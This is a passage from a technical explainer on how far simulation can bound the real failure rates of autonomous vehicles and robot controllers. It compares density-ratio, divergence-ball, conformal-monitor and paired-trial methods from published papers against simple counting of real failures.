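The engineers can also choose P to make β small. Suppose recordings show that at most 85% of real braking happens on dry road, at most 25% on wet road and at most 3% on ice. These limits add up to 113%, so if the engineers divide their simulated runs among the three surfaces in the proportions 85 to 25 to 3, no surface is more than 1.13 times as likely in real braking as in the simulator. They need similar limits for everything else that varies, and the factors for independent variables multiply, so ten factors of 1.13 give β = 3.4. A factor of 3.4 still loosens the bound much less than a discrepancy term of 1 in 100 would. The argument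 also requires the simulator to get the outcomes right under each set of conditions.

Estimating β from images is much harder. The usual way is to train a discriminator on equal numbers of simulated and real images and use its probability s that an image is real to calculate the density ratio, w = s/(1 − s). An estimate of β = 2 requires s to be at most two thirds for every image. As with the H-divergence, a poorly trained discriminator makes the estimate too low. Even a perfect one can't limit the ratio for events that are missing from the real recordings, so the earlier floor of about 3/m for m recordings still applies unless there is some other argument for β, such as the engineers' own choice of P.

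Total variation needs no separate allowance for failures that the simulator never produces, because its worst case already includes them. Including them results in the floor in the first row of the table. Wasserstein balls also include such failures if they lie close enough to simulated runs.

### Weighting simulated failures

If engineers know the density ratio w of every simulated trial, they can estimate q instead of only bounding it with the largest ratio, β. Importance weighting multiplies each simulated failure by its w, and the average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of q. Suppose 10% of simulated braking happens on gravel but only 1% of real braking does, and the controller fails 10% of the time on gravel and never elsewhere. Then p is 1%. The largest density ratio is 1.1, for trials off gravel, so the bound βp is 1.1%. Importance weighting multiplies each failure by 0.1 and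 gives the correct q of 0.1%.

Knowing every ratio exactly gives the engineers no advantage when no simulated run fails, because there are no failures to weight. A real failure rate of q requires a simulated rate of at least q/β, so 1,000 runs without a failure show only that q is at most 0.003β at 95% confidence, which is the same limit as before.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, tested importance weighting against other published bounds. They first listed 25 bounds and checked whether each was usable as a guarantee. None of the original papers had computed its bound in full, though some had computed parts, generally for models simpler than neural networks. Twenty-two of the 25 bounds contain a term that requires labels from the target domain, often the joint error λ or a related quantity.

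They then built two image tasks with a largest density ratio of about 11. The first was to classify digits as 0–4 or 5–9, with plain digits and digits on photographic backgrounds mixed in different proportions in the source and target. The second was to recognise chest X-rays with no finding. Its target images all came from one hospital collection, which supplied about one in eleven of the source images, so each image from that collection was about 11 times as likely to appear in the target as in the source.

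Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds on these tasks for three kinds of network. All four use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of networks drawn at random from around the trained one. The bounds include a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the distribution of weights after training and a "prior" distribution fixed beforehand. When the prior did not depend on the data, this penalty made every bound vacuous on both tasks. They then trained a network for one pass on part of the source data, centred the prior on that network's weights and computed the bounds on the remaining data. Some of these bounds were well below 1.

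An additive bound was the lowest, but one of its terms needs target labels, which the researchers supplied for the comparison. The importance-weighting bound was slightly higher and was the tightest of those that need no target labels. A related bound that multiplies the whole source error by 11 was generally looser, because it gives every mistake the largest weight. The bound based on MMD was loose because the MMD itself was large, and training does not reduce it.

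The conditions were close to ideal. Covariate shift held by construction, every target image could also have come from the source, and the researchers treated the weights as exactly known. None of these conditions is guaranteed when moving from a simulator to real roads. The researchers note that a popular benchmark, which transfers networks from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, blatantly violates the overlap condition, and they warn that small errors in the weights may have large effects.

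### What changes for a finished system

The penalty that made the bounds vacuous disappears for a finished detector tested on fresh data. The prior and the final distribution can both consist of that single detector, so the KL distance between them is zero. The importance-weighting bound becomes

q ≤ (weighted failure rate)/γ + β ln(1/δ) / [2γ(1 − γ)n]

for n simulated trials, confidence 1 − δ and any γ between 0 and 1 that the assessor fixes in advance. With no failures, β = 11 and γ = ½, 1,000 trials give 6.6% at 95% confidence. The simpler argument from the clean record gives half of that, 3.3%. By the simpler argument, a target of 1 in 1,000 takes about 33,000 clean simulated trials, so β = 11 is no obstacle if someone can defend it.

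The other bounds change too. Germain and colleagues' (2016) bound, which multiplies the whole source error, includes a term for how often two randomly drawn networks disagree. This term is zero for a single detector, so the bound reduces to q ≤ βp + η, apart from sampling terms.

The additive bound, the tightest in the experiments, becomes uninformative. Its disagreement terms vanish, and the term that needs target labels becomes |q − p|, the difference between the detector's two error rates. The bound then reduces to q ≤ p + |q − p|, which is true of any two numbers.

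When the system is already finished, the bound therefore doesn't have to account for learning, but it still relies on all the same assumptions about the simulation and the real world. The engineers still have to justify β, η and the claim that the simulator gets outcomes right.

### Where published certificates get their radius

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, an f-divergence-based distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

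H² = ½ × total over all trials of (√P − √Q)²

Their certificate needs only the average and variance of a model's loss, so it applies to any network, whatever its size. For an error rate, and a radius ρ that is not too large, their formula is equivalent to

q ≤ sin²(arcsin √p + arccos(1 − ρ²))

The two-outcome worst case attains this bound, so no smaller bound holds for the whole ball. With a radius of 0.1 and p = 1 in 10,000, the bound is 2.3%. With p = 0 it is still 2.0%, because the Hellinger distance, like total variation, allows for failures that never occur in simulation. Even with p = 0, the radius must be below about 0.022 to meet a target of 1 in 1,000.

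Weber and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 types of object. Earlier certificates based on Wasserstein distance needed limits on how sharply a network's output can change, which are impractical to compute for large networks. The ImageNet certificate is a curve that gives a bound for each possible radius, but it doesn't show which radius applies to a new set of photographs.

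In their other tests they knew the radius because they had constructed the shift. In one, they generated 100,000 random changes in the class frequencies and calculated each distance from the frequencies. In another, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour revealed the answer, then mixed in a share of digits with the colours swapped. The formula explains why the certificates were quite tight for the coloured digits. If a classifier is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones, the bound equals the share of swapped digits, which is the true error.

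Under covariate shift, an assessor could in principle estimate the Hellinger distance from unlabelled inputs, but Weber and colleagues call this largely an open problem. Simply comparing samples fails for the Hellinger distance, as it does for total variation.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies f-divergence balls to a monitor that watches a system while it runs. The monitor predicts the rest of a run and calculates the safety margin by which the run will meet its specification. Simulated runs show how far the monitor overestimates this margin. To be right in 80% of runs without shift, the monitor subtracts the 80th percentile of these errors. If the total variation distance between simulated and real runs may be as large as ε, it subtracts a higher percentile, 80% plus ε.

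With ε = 0.142, that is the 94th percentile. With ε = 0.2 or more, no percentile is usable, and the monitor has no guarantee. In general, the same additive floor means that ε must be smaller than the permitted error rate δ, so a δ of 1 in 1,000 requires a total variation below 1 in 1,000.

The guarantee also limits the error rate across all runs, not the rate among the runs that the monitor clears. At δ = 0.2, a monitor that clears one run in five could be wrong about every run it clears. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) notes that conformal guarantees are averages over all possible calibration samples, so the error rate with an unlucky sample can exceed δ.

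The method takes ε as given. For their experiments, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues estimated it by running the system in the shifted world and smoothing the two sets of prediction errors into curves. In the main test, a simulated robot arm moved a box whose starting position shifted by 1 centimetre in each of two directions. They estimated ε at 0.051 and 0.076, using 800 runs in each world. Both worlds were simulations, and the researchers left out runs in which the arm failed to place the box.

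Even this small shift put almost 10% of the starting positions outside the original range, so a KL or chi-squared radius for whole runs would have been infinite. If the 800 runs had been real and free of failures, they would have bounded q below 0.4% at 95% confidence without needing ε.

Later work keeps the same assumption. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to drone swarms and test it on a change in reference speed from 6 to 5.9. They again estimate ε from runs in the shifted world, but only for validation. They write that ε is often not known exactly in practice, and they treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise compares the assumed limit to those common in robust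 control, and mentions empirical estimates as an option.

Cauchois and colleagues propose choosing the radius from variation within the available data. Their procedure searches for groups of inputs on which the model does unusually badly, ignores groups below a minimum size, and sets the radius high enough to cover the rest. If the minimum is 5% of the data, the density ratio of any remaining group to the full data is at most 20. They describe the method as well motivated but heuristic. If the simulator includes wet roads but no ice, the method can reveal that a controller struggles on wet roads, but not that it would struggle on ice.

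A radius can be justified statistically if it has to cover only sampling error. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the standard formula for the radius around a distribution over a fixed list of categories. The formula becomes accurate as the sample grows. Suppose engineers classify 1,000 real recordings into ten road conditions and simulate each condition at its recorded frequency. At 95% confidence, the KL radius is 0.0085. If the simulated failure rate p is 1 in 10,000 and the simulator is accurate within each condition, the highest real failure rate within that radius is about 33 in 10,000.

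Applying the same formula to 1,000 simulated runs would be a mistake, because the radius would shrink towards zero with more simulation while the difference between simulation and the road stayed the same. Even with 1,000 real recordings, a road condition missing from all of them gets a probability of zero, so every distribution in the KL ball excludes it, although it could make up 0.3% of real driving.

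## Spending real trials on the gap or on the failure rate

Every discrepancy term needs real data, and sometimes those data are real runs of the finished controller. An assessor who can carry out n such runs can use them to measure the gap between simulator and road, as Vincent and colleagues suggest for their α, or to count failures directly. Counting failures nearly always gives the smaller upper bound on the real failure rate.

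### The same runs, used in two ways

Suppose that simulation is free, so the engineers know the simulated distribution of costs exactly, and that a run fails when its cost exceeds a threshold. Let α be the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the earlier discussion of scores, so that q ≤ p + α. To estimate α, the engineers compare the simulated distribution with the costs of their n real runs and take the largest harmful difference, α̂. The one-sided form of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the sampling error to √[ln(1/δ)/2n] with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is about 3, which gives

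q ≤ p + α̂ + √(1.5/n)

If none of the n runs fails, counting gives q ≤ 3/n by the rule of three. For 1,000 runs that is 0.3%, whereas the gap estimate gives at least 3.9%, even when p and α̂ are both zero. The exact binomial limit from counting is lower than the gap error, √(1.5/n), for every n. The rule of three overstates that limit when n is small, so 3/n is lower than the gap error only when n is greater than 6.

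Counting failures also gives a better limit than the gap bound when some runs fail. Let q̂ be the observed share of failures. At the failure threshold, the simulated share of passes is 1 − p and the observed real share is 1 − q̂, so α̂ is at least q̂ − p. The gap bound is therefore at least q̂ + √(1.5/n). Hoeffding's inequality gives q̂ + √(1.5/n) as the limit for a count of failures, and the Clopper–Pearson limit is never higher than Hoeffding's.

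| Failures in 1,000 real runs | 95% limit from counting | Lowest possible limit from the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 13.9% |

The gap estimate does worst for rare failures because its error allowance must cover every threshold, including those that half of the runs exceed, where sampling error is largest. An inequality that adapts to the tail of the distribution would narrow the difference but has little room to reverse it because, as Vincent and colleagues note, no method can improve on the Clopper–Pearson limit without adding randomness to the calculation.

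### When measuring the gap can still pay

The comparison changes if the gap can be estimated from something cheaper than real runs. Suppose engineers can calculate, from speed and distance alone, how hard a car must brake to stop in time, and that their controller fails whenever this number exceeds some threshold. Recordings from any driver then show how often the road demands harder braking than the simulator does. With m independent recordings the error is √(1.5/m), and setting this equal to 3/n gives

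m = n²/6

Matching 1,000 clean runs takes about 167,000 recordings, or 167 for each run. Matching the 2,995 clean runs behind a target of 1 in 1,000 takes about 1.5 million, or 500 for each run. If each car provides one independent recording a minute, a fleet of 100 cars driving eight hours a day would need about a month to collect that many. A target of 1 in a million would take about 1.5 trillion recordings. These numbers apply to a single score, and a richer class of events needs more data. A sharper inequality might need fewer recordings, but because of the earlier floor of about 3/m, it would still need roughly as many recordings as clean runs.

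Plentiful recordings are enough only if the true gap is close to zero and the same inputs lead to the same outcomes in simulation and reality. A gap of 0.5% keeps the bound above 0.5% regardless of the number of recordings, and 598 real runs without a failure would establish the same limit. The earlier tyre model with too much grip fails the second condition.

Measuring the gap makes the most sense for a company that releases many versions of a controller. Testing twenty versions separately, with 2,995 clean runs each, takes about 60,000 real runs. The same 1.5 million recordings could be used for all twenty if each version fails when the same score exceeds some threshold, because the inequality holds at every threshold at once.

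### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Engineers can also use real runs to correct the simulator's failure rate. They recreate each real trial in the simulator, with the same object, starting position and lighting, and compare the two outcomes. They then run many more simulations without real counterparts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) provides the statistical method. The paper uses predictions from a machine-learning model instead of a simulator, for problems such as measuring deforestation.

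Write Y = 1 if a real run fails and S = 1 if its simulated twin fails. With n pairs and N further simulations,

estimate of q = average of S over the N simulations + average of (Y − S) over the n pairs

The second average, called the rectifier, estimates how far the simulator's failure rate is from the real one. Adding it removes the simulator's bias on average, whatever the cause. This does not require covariate shift or a bound on a discrepancy, but the pairs and the further simulations must both represent the distribution of trials in deployment.

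Suppose a robot arm completes 100 paired trials. Both runs fail in 20 of them, only the real run fails in 8, and only the simulated run fails in 2. In 10,000 further simulations the failure rate is 25%. The estimate of q is then 25% + (8 − 2)/100 = 31%, compared with 28% from the real runs alone.

The gain in precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the relevant formula:

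Var(Y − S) = Var(Y) + Var(S) − 2Cov(Y, S)

In the example, this variance is 0.202 + 0.172 − 0.277, or about 0.096, less than half the variance of the real outcomes. The standard error falls from 4.5 to 3.1 percentage points. Reaching 3.1 points without the simulator would take about 205 real runs.

Pairing makes the estimate worse if Var(Y − S) is larger than Var(Y). When real and simulated outcomes vary equally, pairing helps only if their correlation exceeds one half. The 2023 paper includes two cases where the method increased the number of labelled examples needed to reach the same conclusion. With a crude model of deforestation, the number rose from 35 to 40. In a study of proteins with only 1,000 unlabelled examples, it rose from 652 to 869.

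A later version, PPI++, adjusts the weight it gives to the predictions. In theory, it does at least as well as the real data alone once the sample is large enough. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can still do worse with small samples, because it has to estimate the weight from the same data. For normally distributed data, PPI++ improves on the real data alone only if the correlation between predictions and real outcomes is at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.13 for 60 pairs and 0.24 for 20.

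### Savings in robot and driving tests

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies this idea to robot arms in a method called SureSim. SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials if the scores have known limits and the trials are independent draws from the distribution of interest.

The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A robot arm then tried to pick up each object and put it on a plate or in a box, with scores from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. One controller had learned from 200 demonstrations with a tomato. The other was π0, a general-purpose model that the researchers had fine-tuned on seven objects. A single simulated run predicts a single real run poorly, so for each real run the researchers averaged simulated runs from 20 slightly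 different starting positions. They repeated the calculation on 100 random draws, each with 60 paired trials, and added as many as 700 or 2,100 simulated trials with other objects.

| Controller | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a tomato | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
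| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato controller, the 90% confidence interval shrank from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Based on the variances alone, 60 pairs could have been as informative as about 116 real trials, but the published interval is only as narrow as about 80 real trials would give. Some of the difference is probably due to using an interval that holds for small samples. Further simulation doesn't help much, because the rectifier is still estimated from 60 real trials. In the second test, which reused simulated objects to reach 50,000 extra trials, SureSim had got almost all of the possible benefit by 5,000.

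The weak point in the guarantee is the choice of objects. The paired trials used the researchers' own objects, while the further simulations used models from a public library, from which the researchers removed types with no counterpart in the real set. In the second test, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library ones. If the scores differ because the library objects are harder, the estimate of the real score is almost 0.05 too low. The researchers point out that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

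Savings can be much larger when the simulator reconstructs the same scene that a car drove through. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses control variates, a related technique that also relies on the correlation between paired results. For the closest distance at intersections, 138 pairs and 781 further simulations gave the same precision as 807 real runs, with a correlation above 0.9. Distance is a continuous measurement, which is easier to predict than whether a rare failure occurs. The SureSim paper also objects that the control variates method's confidence intervals rely on a variance estimated from a small sample. If that estimate is too low, the intervals are too narrow, and in the paper's tests coverage could get worse as more simulations were added.

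One application shows how easily a small test can make the method look better than it is. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm grasp an E-shaped object and built the simulated scene from a 3D scan of the workspace. They tested the controller π0 and the newer π0.5 with three sets of 20 paired trials and 1,000 further simulations each. Another 300 real trials per controller served as a reference.

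| Controller | Success rate from 20 real trials | Estimate with paired correction | Success rate in 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The standard deviation across the three sets fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes small real tests much more stable, but their paired outcomes suggest otherwise. Simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of 60 pairs for π0.5 and 15 of 60 for π0. At those rates, a corrected estimate from 20 pairs has a standard error of about 12 points for π0.5 and 11 for π0, slightly more than an estimate from the real trials alone. Three sets per controller are too few to show that the spread will stay small, and the close agreement may have been partly luck.

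### Why pairing helps little with rare failures

In all of these tests the robots failed often or the researchers measured a continuous score. A safety case usually concerns a controller that has hardly ever failed. Suppose a controller passes all 1,000 paired trials in both worlds and never fails in millions of further simulations. The real failure rate is exactly

q = p + P(only the real run fails) − P(only the simulated run fails)

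Leaving out the last term gives an upper bound on q. By the rule of three, seeing no real-only failures in 1,000 pairs limits the middle term to 0.3%, so q is at most 0.3% if p is zero. The engineers would get the same limit from the real runs alone. More simulation would only make the estimate of p more precise, and p contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty here.

Pairing can help if failures are uncommon but the simulator predicts each one. Suppose p is exactly 1%, ten of the 1,000 real runs fail, and the simulated twins fail in the same ten trials and no others. The bound is then 1.3%, compared with 1.7% from counting. Few simulators are likely to be this accurate. If a simulator misses half of the real failures and predicts one false failure for each one it misses, disagreements are as common as failures, so the variance of the difference is no lower than that of a plain count.

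The third SureSim test shows the problem at a moderate failure rate. The real robot was nearly perfect, with an average score of 0.983, but the simulated score on the same trials was 0.932. The robot had difficulties in simulation that it didn't have in reality, so the differences between real and simulated scores varied about twice as much as the real scores.

### Measuring fidelity across scenarios

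An average correction can hide a simulator that is accurate in most conditions and badly wrong in a few. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate how the error varies between scenarios, such as operating conditions or survey questions. Applied to failure rates, their method would work as follows:

1. Draw scenarios at random from those the system will meet, and run several real and simulated trials in each.
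2. Calculate a confidence interval for the real failure rate in each scenario. Record the largest difference between the simulated rate and any rate in the interval.
3. Sort these differences and read off a percentile. To cover 90% of scenarios, use a percentile somewhat above the 90th, because some of the intervals will miss the true rate.

The result is a curve that gives a limit on the simulator's error for each share of scenarios. The guarantee applies to a new scenario drawn from the same population and requires no assumptions about how the simulator works. Lin and colleagues say that it does not yet cover simulators whose behaviour depends on earlier time steps, or changes in the mix of scenarios after the test.

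The main demonstration compares language models with people on 235 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model gave 200 simulated answers per question, and the human sample usually had 450 to 500. GPT-4o had the most stable errors of the four models, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had much larger errors on their worst questions. The method can therefore compare simulators and detect rare but severe errors.

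The guarantee is less useful as a bound on q. With 235 scenarios and 95% confidence, it loses about 10.5 percentage points of coverage, so it can never cover more than 89.5% of scenarios. An assessor would have to assume that the controller might always fail in the rest, which adds at least 0.105 to the bound. Reducing this to 0.001 would take over two million scenarios. Tight curves also require many real trials per scenario. Lin and colleagues found the curves very cautious with 50 human answers per question and much tighter with 500. For a robot, 500 real runs in each of 235 scenarios would be 117,500 runs. The same number of independent runs without a failure would put q below 1 in 39,000.

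### Testing whether a deployment fits the verified models

Engineers sometimes verify a controller against a set of models instead of one simulator. They must then show that the real deployment lies inside the set. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this for controllers that rely on a camera or another imperfect sensor.

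Peper and colleagues divide the system's states into small tiles and record how the perception system errs in each. Clopper–Pearson intervals around the error frequencies define a set of possible models, called an interval Markov decision process. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success for any model in the set, which gives an upper limit β on the failure rate. For a new environment, they collect fresh data and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error frequencies lie within the intervals. Together, these steps guarantee with confidence 1 − γ that the failure rate is at most β.

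Wider intervals increase the probability that the deployment fits, but they also admit worse models and so raise β. Neither number accounts for errors in the vehicle's physics, because the method assumes that the engineers know the controller and the dynamics exactly.

In the first case study, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. The set of models allowed a failure rate of up to 42%. In four tests in an unchanged environment, the confidence that the deployment fitted the set was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten tests with a large bias in the position estimates, the confidence was zero, and the agent's success rate ranged from 50.5% down to 2.5%. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they couldn't tell conclusively whether those fell inside the set. A reviewer would most need to know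 how the method handles these smaller biases.

The published confidences are also medians across tiles, but the theorem covers only the most conservative way of combining the tiles' confidences. The deployment fits the set only if the error frequencies in every tile do, and with a median of 0.78, half of the tiles have a confidence of 0.78 or lower.

Direct counting gave a far tighter limit on the same data. All 1,000 runs in each unchanged environment succeeded, and the researchers' 99% interval puts the failure rate at no more than 0.53%. Even at face value, a 42% limit that holds with 78% confidence allows an overall failure probability of about 55%. The method's advantage is that engineers can record perception errors without running the finished controller. After changing the controller, they could repeat the verification with the same recordings, as long as the new controller doesn't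 visit states that the recordings miss. The second case study, a car that must gain momentum to climb a hill, was also simulated, and Peper and colleagues plan to move on to physical systems such as racing drones.

### What to look for in a safety case

Developers of automated vehicles can use standards such as ISO 34502 (2022), a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, and UL 4600 (2020), which covers the evaluation of autonomous products. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites both, along with a 2025 driverless safety report from the self-driving truck company Aurora. A safety case that cites such a standard doesn't necessarily bound the difference between simulation and the road.

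If a safety case relies on a discrepancy inequality, it should state a numerical limit on the difference, the events the limit covers, and the data or assumptions behind it. If it relies on paired trials, it should report how often the real and simulated outcomes disagreed. Other comparisons, such as replayed drives or matched stopping distances, can make a simulator more credible, but they don't bound q without a further argument connecting them to failures.
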